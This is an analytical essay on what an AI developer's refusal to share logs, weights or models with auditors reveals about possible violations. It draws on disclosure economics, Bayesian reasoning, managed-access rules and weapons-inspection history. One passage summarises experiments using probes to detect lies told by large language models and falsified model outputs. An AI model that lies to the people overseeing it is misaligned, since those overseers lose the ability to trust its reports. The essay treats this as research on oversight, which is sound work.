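In Milgrom's model, the buyer can check a statement like "I have reported everything I know". Milgrom recognised that this assumption was extreme, and suggested a version in which nobody could verify how much data the salesman had. Ronald Dye developed such a theory in 1985, followed by Woon-Oh Jung and Young Kwon in 1988. In these models, a party with bad evidence can pretend to have none.

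Suppose a storage fault has wiped the logs of a random quarter of developers, the auditor can't tell which, and disclosure is free. Under the equation that Bertomeu and colleagues adapt from Jung and Kwon, developers that still have their logs disclose scores above 33 and hide the rest. Half of the silent developers have lost their logs, and they average 50, like the population as a whole. The other half are hiding their logs and average 17. Silent developers therefore average 33 overall, so the auditor is right to assign that score to a developer that stays silent.

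If disclosure also costs 15 points, the two problems reinforce each other. Some developers with respectable records now stay silent as well, because the company they keep by doing so is less shameful. The table shows the results, taking a score below 10 as a violation:

| Conditions | Which developers stay silent | Their average score | Probability that a silent developer is a violator |
|---|---|---|---|
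| Disclosure is free and everyone has a log | Only those at 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Disclosure costs 15 points | Those below 30 | 15 | 33% |
| A quarter have no log | That quarter, and others below 33 | 33 | 20% |
| Disclosure costs 15 points and a quarter have no log | That quarter, and others below 50 | 35 | 16% |

The prior is 10% in every row, so fairly ordinary assumptions are enough to make a refusal a moderate reason for suspicion rather than proof of a violation. The exact figures assume that scores are evenly spread, which may not be true of real developers.

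A party can also admit to having some evidence but understate how much it has. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) gives the example of a hedge fund whose investors don't know when it began trading. The fund can leave out bad early years by pretending to be younger than it is. An AI developer could similarly hide earlier alerts by falsely claiming that it only began logging them in April.

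Auditors can address this problem, unlike most of the costs of disclosure. If the monitoring contractor confirms that the March log exists, a lost log can no longer explain the developer's silence, so continued silence becomes stronger evidence of a violation. It is still not proof, because a compliant developer might withhold the log to avoid those costs.

### When the developer chooses what to show

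In Milgrom's main model, the buyer has time for everything the salesman shows. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few of the salesman's many pieces of data. The salesman then shows the most favourable ones, and a rational buyer assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst item shown. However suspicious the buyer is, the salesman can't disclose everything, because he has more data than the buyer can take in.

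If a developer selects a hundred transcripts from millions for a small team of auditors, it has refused nothing, and every transcript may be genuine, but the selection can still mislead them. Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) compared selection with concealment in a similar situation, an experiment in which a sender chose verifiable evidence from a larger pool. They concluded that selection often distorts the evidence more than concealment does. Some senders disliked deceiving people and revealed more than the theory predicted, but auditors can hardly rely on developers to do the same.

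Developers already select evidence when they describe their products. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), a study of markets for AI systems, notes that suppliers can highlight good benchmark results while under-reporting limitations and safety risks, and that unravelling is often incomplete in practice. Similarly, when nutrition labels were voluntary, makers of healthier food tended to use them, while makers of less healthy food often did not.

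Refusal and consent are both weaker evidence if violators can fake logs without the auditor detecting it. In the main example, 60% of violators refused. If half of these could instead consent and produce a convincing false log, only 30% of violators would refuse, and a refusal would raise the probability of a violation from 10% to only 14%. Consent would lower the probability from 10% to 9%, rather than to 5% as before.

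### When observers are not sceptical enough

Unravelling also requires people to think badly of silence. Researchers can tell whether people think badly enough of it more easily in a laboratory, where the experimenter knows what the silent party is hiding, than in ordinary life, where nobody finds out.

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had participants play a game in which a sender decided whether to reveal private information and a receiver then judged what it was. They also asked both players what they believed, which helped to separate bad reasoning from carelessness. Senders revealed good information and withheld bad information. How much they withheld depended closely on how they expected receivers to react, and on average their expectations were right. Many receivers assumed that withheld information was better than it was, at least when they didn't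 get repeated feedback about what silent senders had been hiding.

So the senders were not simply failing to understand the theory. They concealed bad news because concealing it worked.

The scores used earlier can illustrate the size of the effect. Suppose disclosure is free and every developer has its log. Half the observers ignore silence and still assume a score of 50, while the rest correctly infer the silent group's average. Every developer scoring below 33 then stays silent. These developers average 17, but observers on average assume 33. If the legal minimum is 10, 30% of the silent developers are violators, but the naive observers still estimate 10%.

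This error makes naive observers too lenient, since a silent developer is on average worse than they think. An auditor might make the opposite error when disclosure is expensive or records have been lost, and be too harsh by reading silence as the worst possible news.

Later experiments have mostly found the same weakness. Montero and Sheth (2019), in *Naivety about hidden information*, tested whether receivers became more sceptical if they could consult others or if the game had a realistic setting. Neither made much difference. Senders with middling information also hid it more often than was in their interest, given how receivers behaved. Benndorf, Kübler and Normann likewise found that people concealed information that was better than the worst, and explained this by how many steps ahead people reason. Someone who follows the chain of scores for only two steps will see why a developer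 with a score of 30 should disclose it, but not why one with a score of 20 should.

Wishful thinking further reduces scepticism about withheld information. In *Motivated Skepticism*, Hagenbach and Saucet (2025) varied whether the hidden information reflected on the receivers themselves. Receivers were significantly less sceptical when the sceptical conclusion would have been unflattering to them. When it would have flattered them, they were no more sceptical than in a neutral game. An auditor who has certified a developer three years in a row has a similar motive to be less sceptical about a missing log in the fourth year.

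Professional auditors should do better than laboratory volunteers because they are trained to be suspicious. But the finding about feedback also applies to them. A drug inspector who is refused records may get them at the next visit and learn what they contained. Auditors of AI developers have had few such chances so far, so it is hard for them to learn how much suspicion a refusal deserves.

### What a refusal is evidence of

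An audit can cover many possible violations, and a refusal has a separate likelihood ratio for each. Withholding security logs is evidence of poor security, because developers with poor security have a reason to hide those logs that other developers lack. Filing incident reports late gives a developer no special reason to hide its security logs.

There may still be an indirect link, though usually a weak one, since a company that is careless about one duty may be careless about others. Suppose that 10% of developers have unlawfully poor security, and that a developer's refusal to share its security logs raises the probability that it is one of them to 25%. Suppose also that 20% of developers with poor security file incident reports late, compared with 9% of the rest. The refusal then raises the probability of late reporting only from about 10% to 12%. An auditor who writes that the company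 "probably has other problems too" is claiming much more than the evidence supports.

A refusal may also hide something embarrassing that isn't a violation. The March log might show that staff had reviewed every alert but made crude jokes about customers in the comments. It might also reveal a fault in a different product, or an employee's private misconduct. In the main example, 180 of the 900 compliant developers refuse. If 90 of the 900 have something embarrassing in their logs and refuse as often as violators do, nearly half of all the developers that refuse have a log they would be ashamed of, but the probability of a violation is still 25%. It could therefore be reasonable to guess that a developer that refuses is hiding something, but still a mistake to assume that it broke the rule.

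Whether a violation occurred is a separate question from how serious it was and when it happened. If a developer promised to review every serious alert within a day, it broke that promise whether it reviewed one alert an hour late or never opened forty alerts. A refusal is consistent with either. If the request covered March, the refusal is evidence mainly about March.

The pattern of what a developer refuses can narrow things down. If it withholds the logs for every month on grounds of confidentiality, a general policy would explain this whether or not staff read the alerts. If it hands over January, February and April and withholds only March, confidentiality explains very little, because the other logs are presumably just as confidential. Few compliant developers would produce this pattern, so it is much stronger evidence about March than a blanket refusal would be. (The auditor should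 still check for a storage fault.)

People are not good at drawing inferences from selective disclosure. In the experiment in *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, senders knew about more than one attribute and could disclose only some of what they knew. Senders expected that if they disclosed only one attribute, receivers would become more suspicious of the others. But receivers did not become more suspicious, and they failed to connect what the sender had chosen to reveal with what was missing.

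### Counting the same suspicion twice

Auditors often ask for a record because they already suspect something. Suppose an employee tells the auditor that staff ignored alerts in March, and that such a tip is three times as likely if staff did ignore them as if they didn't. The tip raises the probability of a violation from 10% to 25%. The auditor asks for the log and the developer refuses. If the refusal also has a likelihood ratio of 3, the probability rises to 50%. This calculation is correct because the tip and the refusal are separate pieces of evidence and the auditor has counted each once.

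If the auditor then writes that the refusal is especially damning "in light of the tip" and raises the probability of a violation again, the tip has been counted twice. The starting probability of 25% already included it, so the second count raises the probability from 50% to 75% without any new evidence. This error is easy to make in a long report, where one chapter may use the tip to explain why the auditor asked for the log and another may use it to interpret the refusal.

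A refusal can be weaker evidence of a violation when the developer knows it is under suspicion. If the tip has reached the newspapers, a compliant developer may expect a hostile audit and refuse on its lawyers' advice, when it would have cooperated with a routine one. If this doubles the refusal rate among compliant developers from 20% to 40%, and 60% of violators still refuse, the likelihood ratio falls from 3 to 1.5. A refusal then raises the probability of a violation from 25% to 33%, rather than to 50%. Iraq's obstruction of weapons inspectors before the 2003 invasion is the best-known case in which suspicious observers read too much into such conduct.

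A good reputation changes who stays silent as well. Chen and Jin (2026), in *When Public Signals Backfire*, gave receivers a public signal about the hidden information before the sender decided whether to disclose. The more favourable the signal, the less often senders disclosed, and the more generously receivers interpreted silence. Receivers could end up knowing less than they would have without the signal. The loss was greatest when the signal was moderately reliable, because it was then good enough to influence people but too poor to replace the missing information. A respectable safety rating from an outside group could have this effect on an audit. Developers with good ratings could refuse more at little cost to their reputations, and the auditor would have only the rating to go on. (A penalty for refusing would change who refuses too.)

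The violation rate in past refusals can mislead an auditor if those developers were already under suspicion. Suppose a regulator finds that half of the developers that refused its past audits turned out to be violators. If it had asked only developers already under suspicion, with a prior of 25%, a likelihood ratio of 3 would produce that rate. In a routine annual audit with a prior of 10%, the same ratio gives 25%. A regulator that applied the 50% figure to every refusal would overestimate the probability of a violation by developers that nobody had suspected.

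Auditors can make the same error with repeated refusals. If an auditor asks for the March log five times and treats each refusal as fresh evidence with a ratio of 3, the probability of a violation climbs from 10% to 96%. But multiplying the ratios this way is valid only if one refusal makes the next no more likely, both among violators and among compliant developers. When Cheng and colleagues broke down old criminal trials into separate items of evidence, they labelled which items overlapped and multiplied only where the items were roughly independent. Five refusals that all follow from one company policy provide about as much evidence as one, so the probability rises only to about 25%.

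## Legitimate reasons for refusing and how to test them

Many careful companies have a policy of never letting their model weights leave their premises, so refusing to hand them over is weak evidence of a violation. But a violator can cite the same policy just as easily. The auditor therefore has to work out how much the company's stated reason would justify withholding if it were true, and then whether it is true.

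### What each reason can justify

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) points out that companies resist giving auditors access to their models partly to protect trade secrets. The worry is reasonable, because outsiders who can only send prompts to a model can still work out features of its design, extract some of its training data and train another model to imitate it. A developer can therefore ask for a confidentiality agreement, object to an auditor who also works for a competitor, and keep some details out of the published report. It has a much weaker case for showing the auditor nothing, because auditors bound to confidentiality routinely see secrets. Trade secrecy is also a reason to restrict only information that a competitor could use, which may include how the developer rewards its models in training but not when an employee opened an alert.

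The theft of model weights is a more serious danger, because anyone who has the weights has the model. In February 2023 Meta gave approved outside researchers access to LLaMA, a model it was still developing, and the whole model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) cite this case in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a study for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. They also describe a 2025 attack in which thieves stole a trusted outside supplier's login tokens and used them to take data from the supplier's customers. Thieves could use an auditor's account in the same way.

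The study includes a matrix that rates how far each type of access would help with each type of harm. A high rating means that the attack would be much harder without that access, a medium one that the access helps noticeably, and a low one that it contributes only indirectly. Part of the matrix looks like this, with a dash where the study gives no rating:

| Type of access | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Bypassing its safeguards | Accidental exposure |
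|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending prompts and reading answers | Medium | – | High | Low |
| Reading weights and internal activity | High | – | Medium | High |
| Changing weights or internal activity | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | – | Medium | Low | High |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Low | Medium | High |

An auditor can use the matrix to check whether a reason fits the material. Fear of model theft, for example, is a poor reason for a developer to withhold evaluation results, because nobody can rebuild a model from its test scores. The developer could more plausibly say that the results would show an attacker which safeguards are weak. The ratings are rough, though. Hurel and colleagues call them indicative and based them on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, and Google supported the project. The dash for training data is also questionable, since they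 say elsewhere in the study that such data could help someone replicate a model.

Users' privacy can justify removing names and the contents of conversations from the March log. To check whether staff reviewed every serious alert within a day, the auditor needs to know how serious each alert was, when it arrived and when someone opened it. The developer can supply all of that without revealing customers' messages. If the auditor suspects that staff relabelled serious alerts as minor ones, it will have to read some messages, but it can choose a small sample and read them on the premises. Privacy never justifies deleting whole entries, because the auditor then can't count the alerts.

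Legal privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. It allows a developer to withhold its lawyer's memo on whether the company is liable for ignoring alerts, but it doesn't cover the alert log, even if the developer sent the lawyer a copy, because the log existed for another purpose. Developers also have reason to be careful with the memo because, if they show it to an auditor, they may lose the right to keep it from people who sue them.

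Some safety tests produce hazardous information, such as workable instructions for making a weapon. A developer can reasonably restrict these transcripts to auditors with the clearance and equipment to handle them. The hazard doesn't justify withholding the number of tests, how often the safeguards failed or the name of the manager who approved the release. It is also a weaker reason for refusing an auditor that already runs such tests. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, tested two OpenAI models on a simulated network attack without the usual safeguards, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*.

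Developers and auditors may also honestly disagree about whether a request is reasonable. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise outside evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", but Hurel and colleagues note that there is no agreed interpretation of "sufficient access". They advise evaluators to ask only for what a particular evaluation needs. If an auditor demands the full model weights to check whether staff read their alerts, nearly every developer will refuse, and the auditor will learn nothing from the refusal. An excessive request justifies giving the auditor less than it asked for, but not refusing altogether.

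A developer may have good reasons to distrust an auditor, such as a leak in an earlier audit, poor security or a financial tie to a rival. These can justify asking for a different auditor or better security, but not going without an auditor. The simplest check is to propose a replacement with equal expertise and none of the alleged faults. If the developer rejects that auditor and the next one too, it probably objects to being audited at all.

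Export control differs from the other reasons because the developer may face penalties for giving access. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, including its own foreign employees in the United States, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. Anthropic said it could not block only foreign persons at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. Two weeks later the department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the requirement for Mythos 5.

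While such a control is in force, it justifies withholding the model from a foreign auditor, but not from an American auditor with American staff, and it doesn't justify withholding records it doesn't cover. The June exemptions suggest that a developer can ask the government to add its auditor to the list. Some caution is understandable, however. The weights of these models stay in the United States while people abroad use them through the cloud, and Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, argues that it is unclear what counts as exporting a model.

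### Testing a reason

Suppose the Illinois developer says it can't hand over the March log "for security reasons". The auditor can't check this explanation because almost anything could be a security reason. The auditor should ask which entries are dangerous, who could misuse them and how. If the developer answers that 40 of the log's 3,000 entries describe an unrepaired flaw in its network, that answer is much more useful because it could turn out to be false.

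The specific answer also shows how much the developer has left unexplained. If 40 entries describe the flaw, the developer has a reason to withhold only those 40, and the auditor should treat withholding the other 2,960 as an unexplained refusal. The flaw doesn't justify withholding even the 40 if the developer has already handed over a February log that describes it.

A developer with a real secret and nothing else to hide usually wants to find some other way of satisfying the auditor. It might black out the 40 entries, delay them until it has repaired the flaw, or let one person read them on site. Its willingness to do so is better evidence than the eloquence of its objection. (An alternative counts only if it could answer the auditor's question. A slide presentation on the company's commitment to security couldn't.)

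The auditor should also ask who else has seen the material. If the developer gave the same log to an insurer and a marketing consultant, it can hardly claim that the log is too sensitive for an auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement. Unequal access can still be legitimate if, for example, the insurer saw only a summary or accepted security terms that the auditor rejected.

A neutral party may be able to confirm a developer's reason for refusing without revealing the information it wants to protect. In lawsuits, a party that claims privilege commonly lists each document it withholds, with the date, author, recipients and reason. A judge can then read any disputed document in private. For the March log, the two sides could choose a security expert to read the 40 entries and report only whether they describe a live flaw.

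A good check can separate the innocent refusals from the others quite well. In the main example, 60 violators and 180 compliant developers refused. Suppose a neutral expert confirms the reasons of 160 of the compliant developers but only 20 of the violators. The probability that a developer with a confirmed reason is a violator is then 20 out of 180, or 11%, which is almost the same as before the refusal. For a developer whose reason fails the check, it is 40 out of 60, or 67%. A confirmed reason doesn't prove compliance, because a developer that ignored its alerts may also have real flaws in its network.

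### Managed access

The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, faced a harder version of this problem. A member state that suspects another of cheating can call for a challenge inspection of any site on the other's territory, public or private, and the inspected state has no right to refuse. But the site might be an ordinary chemical plant with valuable processes, or a military base with secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, and a state could use a false accusation to spy on it.

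Under the treaty's managed access rules, the inspected state may protect secrets by removing sensitive papers from offices, covering displays and equipment, and logging off its computers. It may limit sample analysis to checking whether particular chemicals are present, so that inspectors learn nothing about the rest of a secret formula. It may also let inspectors choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering them all, and in exceptional cases it may admit only individual inspectors to part of a site.

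In exchange, a state that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' concern by other means. A state that covers a machine, for example, might let them measure it or look at the pipes that run into it. The state therefore can't end the discussion simply by declaring something secret. It is uncertain how well this works under pressure, because no state called for a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years.

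AI auditors can borrow most of these methods. The simplest is an on-site reading room, where the auditor reads the original log on the developer's computer and takes no copy. The Illinois law already allows such conditions. They suit a short document better than a large database.

For model weights, Hurel and colleagues recommend secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer's hardware that isolate their contents from the rest of the machine. The developer could load the weights, the auditor could load its tests, and only the results that both sides had agreed on would come out. This works well when the auditor can write its questions in advance, but less well for an investigation, where each question depends on what the auditor has just found. The auditor also has to make sure that the weights in the enclave belong to the model the public is using.

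An auditor can also split its team. A few cleared members read the secret material and answer questions from their colleagues, who write the report without seeing that material. The developer then has to trust only the cleared members with its secrets. But their colleagues will miss problems they don't think to ask about, so the cleared members need permission to raise concerns unprompted.

Hurel and colleagues also list logging and reviewing evaluators' sessions among the protections against theft. This conflicts with the European Commission's power to have logging switched off so that a provider can't see what the evaluators are testing. Both concerns are valid, and an independent custodian could address both by keeping the session logs and opening them only if there is evidence of theft.

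OpenAI gave outside researchers a kind of managed access for the investigation of the Hugging Face incident. According to Goyal and colleagues, the three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved in the attack, and had to let OpenAI remove non-public information from their report. Limits like these may protect real secrets. But under a rule like the one in the chemical weapons treaty, OpenAI would also have had to offer the researchers another way to find out what they could have learned by querying the model.

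An offer of managed access also makes a refusal stronger evidence of a violation. Suppose the auditor offers the 240 developers that refused to hand over the March log, 60 of them violators, a supervised reading of the log on their premises, with no copying. If 50% of the violators refuse this as well, but only 5% of the compliant developers do, then 30 violators and 9 compliant developers have refused both requests. The probability that a developer in this group is a violator is about 77%, up from 25% after the first refusal. The second refusal has a likelihood ratio of 10, compared with 3 for the first, because the offer removed the fear of leaks that explained most of the innocent refusals.

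The 50% and 5% are rates among developers that have already refused once, so the calculation doesn't count the same policy twice. If the developer accepts, the probability that it is a violator falls from 25% to 15% before the auditor reads anything, because only 30 of the 201 developers that accept are violators.

A refusal is weaker evidence of a violation when the offer is unattractive. Suppose the auditor insists on starting the next morning and bringing its own laptop, and 25% of compliant developers refuse for that reason. The 30 violators are now among 75 developers that refuse, so the probability that a refusing developer is a violator rises only to 40%. An auditor that wants to learn from a refusal should therefore make the offer as easy to accept as it can while ensuring that the audit would still answer its question.

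### Replacing one kind of access with another

A developer that won't let an auditor inspect the inside of its model may offer something else, such as more queries. Goyal and colleagues tested when such an offer makes up for the missing access. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors, and compared how well the probes did with different combinations of three resources: how far into the model their access extended, how many queries they had, and how large they were, as a measure of computing power.

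In the first task, the probes estimated a model's fairness gap, which is the difference between its average predictions for two groups of people. The researchers used 1,650 small models they had trained themselves. Deeper access to a model reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smaller probes. This makes sense because the fairness gap is a property of the model's answers, so an auditor with enough answers can measure it.

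The second task is closer to the problem of obstruction. The probes had to detect when a dishonest developer, asked how its model responded to one input, reported the response to a different one. Goyal and colleagues scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes given only the model's final yes-or-no prediction stayed at about 0.5, and extra queries or computing power did not make up for the missing access. The score rose by 0.08 on average when the probes were also given the number behind the prediction, by another 0.06 with the model's last internal layer, and by 0.05 with the first layer, which is closest to the input.

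The third task was to detect lies told by four large language models. The result was mixed:

| What the probe could see | Score with 100 transcripts | Score with 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Text and word probabilities | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| The same, plus one internal layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

On average, 100 transcripts with access to the model's internals worked slightly better than 3,000 without it. Showing the probe more than one layer added almost nothing, so a developer could reasonably offer one layer and keep the rest secret. But the models differed, and for the Mistral model, more transcripts could make up for the missing layers.

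Probes trained on one type of lie also scored lower on others, falling from 0.99 to 0.67 on average, even with full access and all the data. For some types of lie, more access made them worse. A developer can't fairly be blamed for a poor lie detector, and an auditor shouldn't assume that deeper access would have shown whether the model was lying.

These experiments can't settle how much access a real audit needs. Two of the three used tiny models, the third used a standard set of recorded lies, and better methods might achieve more with the same resources. But the experiments do show that the auditor has to judge a substitute by the question the audit is meant to answer. To test whether a hiring model treats men and women alike, 100,000 queries are probably enough, even if the developer keeps the model's internals secret. If the auditor suspects that the developer is tampering with the answers,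 the same offer is nearly worthless, because it only provides more of those answers.

### When a government prevents access

The most prominent AI case in which a government may have caused the refusal involves the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 for approved partners only, and the institute had not received it for testing. This was the first time that had happened with an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The Financial Times reported that similar American organisations did have access.

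The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed part of this in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, he wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. He also confirmed that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

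The evidence for the White House's role is weaker. In late September, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the institute until American authorities had tested them. Its two anonymous sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. The reported purpose was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model", which is hard to reconcile with the institute's early access to GPT-6 Astra unless American authorities had already finished testing it.

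It is also uncertain whether the request explains what happened with Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* presents the request as the cause. But Politico's report concerned later models, and NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* cites Bloomberg as reporting that Anthropic gave the institute no explanation.

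The institute has since regained at least some access. On 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Telegraph reported that the White House had changed its policy after he lobbied for the change. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers had never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely. Narayan was cautious about how long the access would last. By 1 December the institute had also tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Neither the institute nor Anthropic appears to have said whether the institute ever received Mythos 5.1.

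Anthropic did not commit an access breach on these facts. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) explain in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute has no legal power to demand models and depends on the goodwill of developers. The institute could not verify anything about Mythos 5.1, but the refusal is very weak evidence that something was wrong with the model. If Anthropic excluded every foreign organisation and let American ones in, it was applying a rule about nationality, not hiding the model from all outside testers. Its silence about the reason counts against it a little, because the institute had no explanation to check.

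When a developer says it refused an audit because of the government's wishes, the auditor should find out whether the government gave an order or made a request. The June export controls were an order. The White House reportedly only made a request, so the companies could in principle have declined, although few would want to offend a government that had shut down two of Anthropic's models three months earlier. The developer should at least be able to say who contacted it, when, and which models were covered. If it can't, the auditor may wonder whether it is using the government's wishes as an excuse.

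If a government orders every developer to refuse, a refusal is no evidence of a violation, and a developer with a 10% probability of violation stays at 10%. An auditor who is unsure whether such an order exists can account for that uncertainty. For example, if there is an even chance of an order, and without one 60% of violators and 20% of compliant developers would refuse, then overall 80% of violators and 60% of compliant developers would refuse. A refusal then raises the probability of violation from 10% to only 13%, so even a plausible rumour of an order removes most of the evidence against the developer.

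### The blocked inspections of Chinese audit firms

A long dispute between the United States and China shows what inspectors can find once a government stops blocking them. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the American regulator of auditors, inspects the firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges, wherever those firms are. For more than a decade, the Chinese authorities kept it from fully inspecting firms in mainland China and Hong Kong, citing national sovereignty and state secrets. The firms could not have let the inspectors in without defying their government.

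Congress responded in 2020 with the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. The Act barred a company's shares from trading in the United States if a foreign government prevented the board from inspecting the company's auditor for three consecutive years, later reduced to two. This put pressure on companies that had not caused the problem, but the threat of delisting gave the Chinese government a reason to negotiate. The two sides reached an agreement in August 2022. American inspectors worked in Hong Kong that autumn, and in December the board announced that it had received complete access for the first time.

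The inspectors examined a small number of audits at two firms, KPMG Huazhen and PwC Hong Kong, and found serious deficiencies in most of them. Such a deficiency means the firm had too little evidence for its opinion on a company's accounts, though the accounts may still have been correct. The board's chair called the results unacceptable but said high deficiency rates were not unexpected in places the board was inspecting for the first time.

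The firms would have been closed to inspectors whether their work was good or bad, so the block was no evidence that any one of them was hiding bad work, or that its work was sound. But firms that nobody inspects have less reason to be careful and fewer chances to learn of their mistakes, and their work may be worse as a result. An AI developer that its government has shielded from auditors for years may deserve a higher prior probability of bad work than one that auditors visit every year, even though the refusal itself is no evidence either way.

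A developer under an order can still apply for a licence, hand over whatever the order doesn't cover, preserve the rest until the order ends, and ask the government to approve an auditor it trusts. A compliant developer has good reason to do these things, since it would benefit from an audit. If the developer does none of them, and particularly if it lobbied for the order, the auditor can draw the same inference as from a voluntary refusal.

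## What refused weapons inspections turned out to mean

Like the American inspectors who finally got into the Chinese audit firms, weapons inspectors have sometimes found out what was behind a refusal, usually after a war or a change of government.

The longest record of refused inspections comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog. Countries without nuclear weapons that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty promise not to make any, and each signs a safeguards agreement that lets IAEA inspectors check its nuclear material. The inspectors are mainly looking for diversion, which *IAEA safeguards* (Carlson, 2022) defines as using nuclear material for a purpose the agreement prohibits, such as making a bomb.

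### The rule on failing to verify

The diplomats who negotiated the standard safeguards agreement, INFCIRC/153, doubted that inspectors could ever prove diversion, so paragraph 19 allows the IAEA's Board of Governors, a committee of member states, to act without proof. The Board may report a country to the UN Security Council if it finds that the agency is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion". The Board must first consider how much assurance inspections have provided and give the country every reasonable opportunity to reassure it.

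Carlson argues that a finding of diversion would require more evidence, enough for the Board to conclude that diversion was more likely than not. Suppose its members thought there was a 15% chance that a country had taken plutonium for a weapon. They couldn't find that the country had done so, but they could fairly find that inspectors had been unable to rule it out, and report the country under paragraph 19.

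The Arms Control Association's *Defining Noncompliance* explains that the Board can also find a country in non-compliance under the IAEA's Statute. In Carlson's view, a country that stops inspectors from doing their work has committed a serious breach, whether or not it diverted any nuclear material. He allows for exceptions, such as a major safety problem that temporarily closes a site, but the country must then help inspectors find another way to do their job, much as it would under managed access.

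The Board can therefore reach the same three findings as an AI auditor. News reports often confuse access breaches with substantive violations because "non-compliance" covers both.

### North Korea

North Korea's safeguards agreement came into force in April 1992. The next month it declared a small amount of plutonium, which it said it had separated from used reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990. The IAEA's samples suggested several operations. Hans Blix, then head of the agency, told the Security Council that the declared plutonium and the declared waste were like two gloves that didn't match, according to the IAEA's published text of his briefing (1993). The mismatch suggested that there was more of both, but the IAEA couldn't tell from its samples whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

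A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but separating each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste, so the inspectors looked for the waste. In September 1992 North Korea let two officials visit a building near the plant, where they saw a single storey containing some military equipment. Satellite pictures taken during its construction later showed a lower floor, which landscaping had since hidden. Other pictures showed a second site, laid out like a waste store, being covered with earth, trees and shrubs.

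On 9 February 1993 the IAEA formally asked to take samples at both sites and to see more records. It had never before demanded a special inspection of an undeclared site. North Korea refused, objecting that the sites were military and that the agency had used information from a third party, according to the *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993). In March North Korea added that an American and South Korean military exercise had put it in a "state of semi war". The IAEA offered to discuss ways of protecting military secrets, as long as inspectors could still take samples. North Korea still refused and announced that it was leaving the treaty.

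On 1 April the Board found North Korea "in non-compliance with its obligations under its Safeguards Agreement" because the country had denied access. It also found that the agency was "not able to verify" that there had been no diversion, but it did not find that North Korea had diverted plutonium. Blix went a little further, telling the Security Council that the agency's findings pointed to undeclared plutonium, but he based this on samples the agency had analysed before the formal refusal.

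Inspectors never established what was at the two sites. A 1994 deal with the United States postponed the special inspections, and years later the IAEA still couldn't verify North Korea's first declaration, according to a statement reproduced by the Acronym Institute. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, so the early suspicions about its aims look right. But the test doesn't show how much plutonium the country was hiding in 1993, because it had since obtained more from fuel it removed from its reactor in 1994.

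### Iraq

In Iraq, obstruction first hid weapons programmes and later hid the fact that there were no stockpiles left to find.

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes, and its longer-range missiles, under inspection. That June, Iraqi soldiers kept inspectors out of a military base, then fired warning shots as the inspectors photographed trucks leaving it. The trucks were carrying uranium enrichment equipment. In July, Iraq admitted to a secret enrichment programme, and the IAEA's Board found it in non-compliance. In September, Iraqi officials held a team of inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days to stop them leaving with documents about nuclear weapons. Iraq also denied producing biological weapons until 1995.

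Anyone who took these early refusals as signs of a violation was right. But in the summer of 1991 Iraq also secretly destroyed most of its remaining banned weapons and kept poor records of the destruction. This broke the requirement to destroy them under inspectors' supervision and left Iraq with little proof that they were gone.

Iraq kept delaying inspectors and turning them away from places it called sensitive. In December 1998 Richard Butler, who led the inspectors, reported that his commission was "not able to conduct the substantive disarmament work mandated to it" and so couldn't give the Security Council the assurances it wanted about Iraq's weapons. He was reporting that the inspectors could not verify whether Iraq had disarmed, not that it had weapons. The United States and Britain began bombing Iraq the next day, and inspectors did not return for almost four years.

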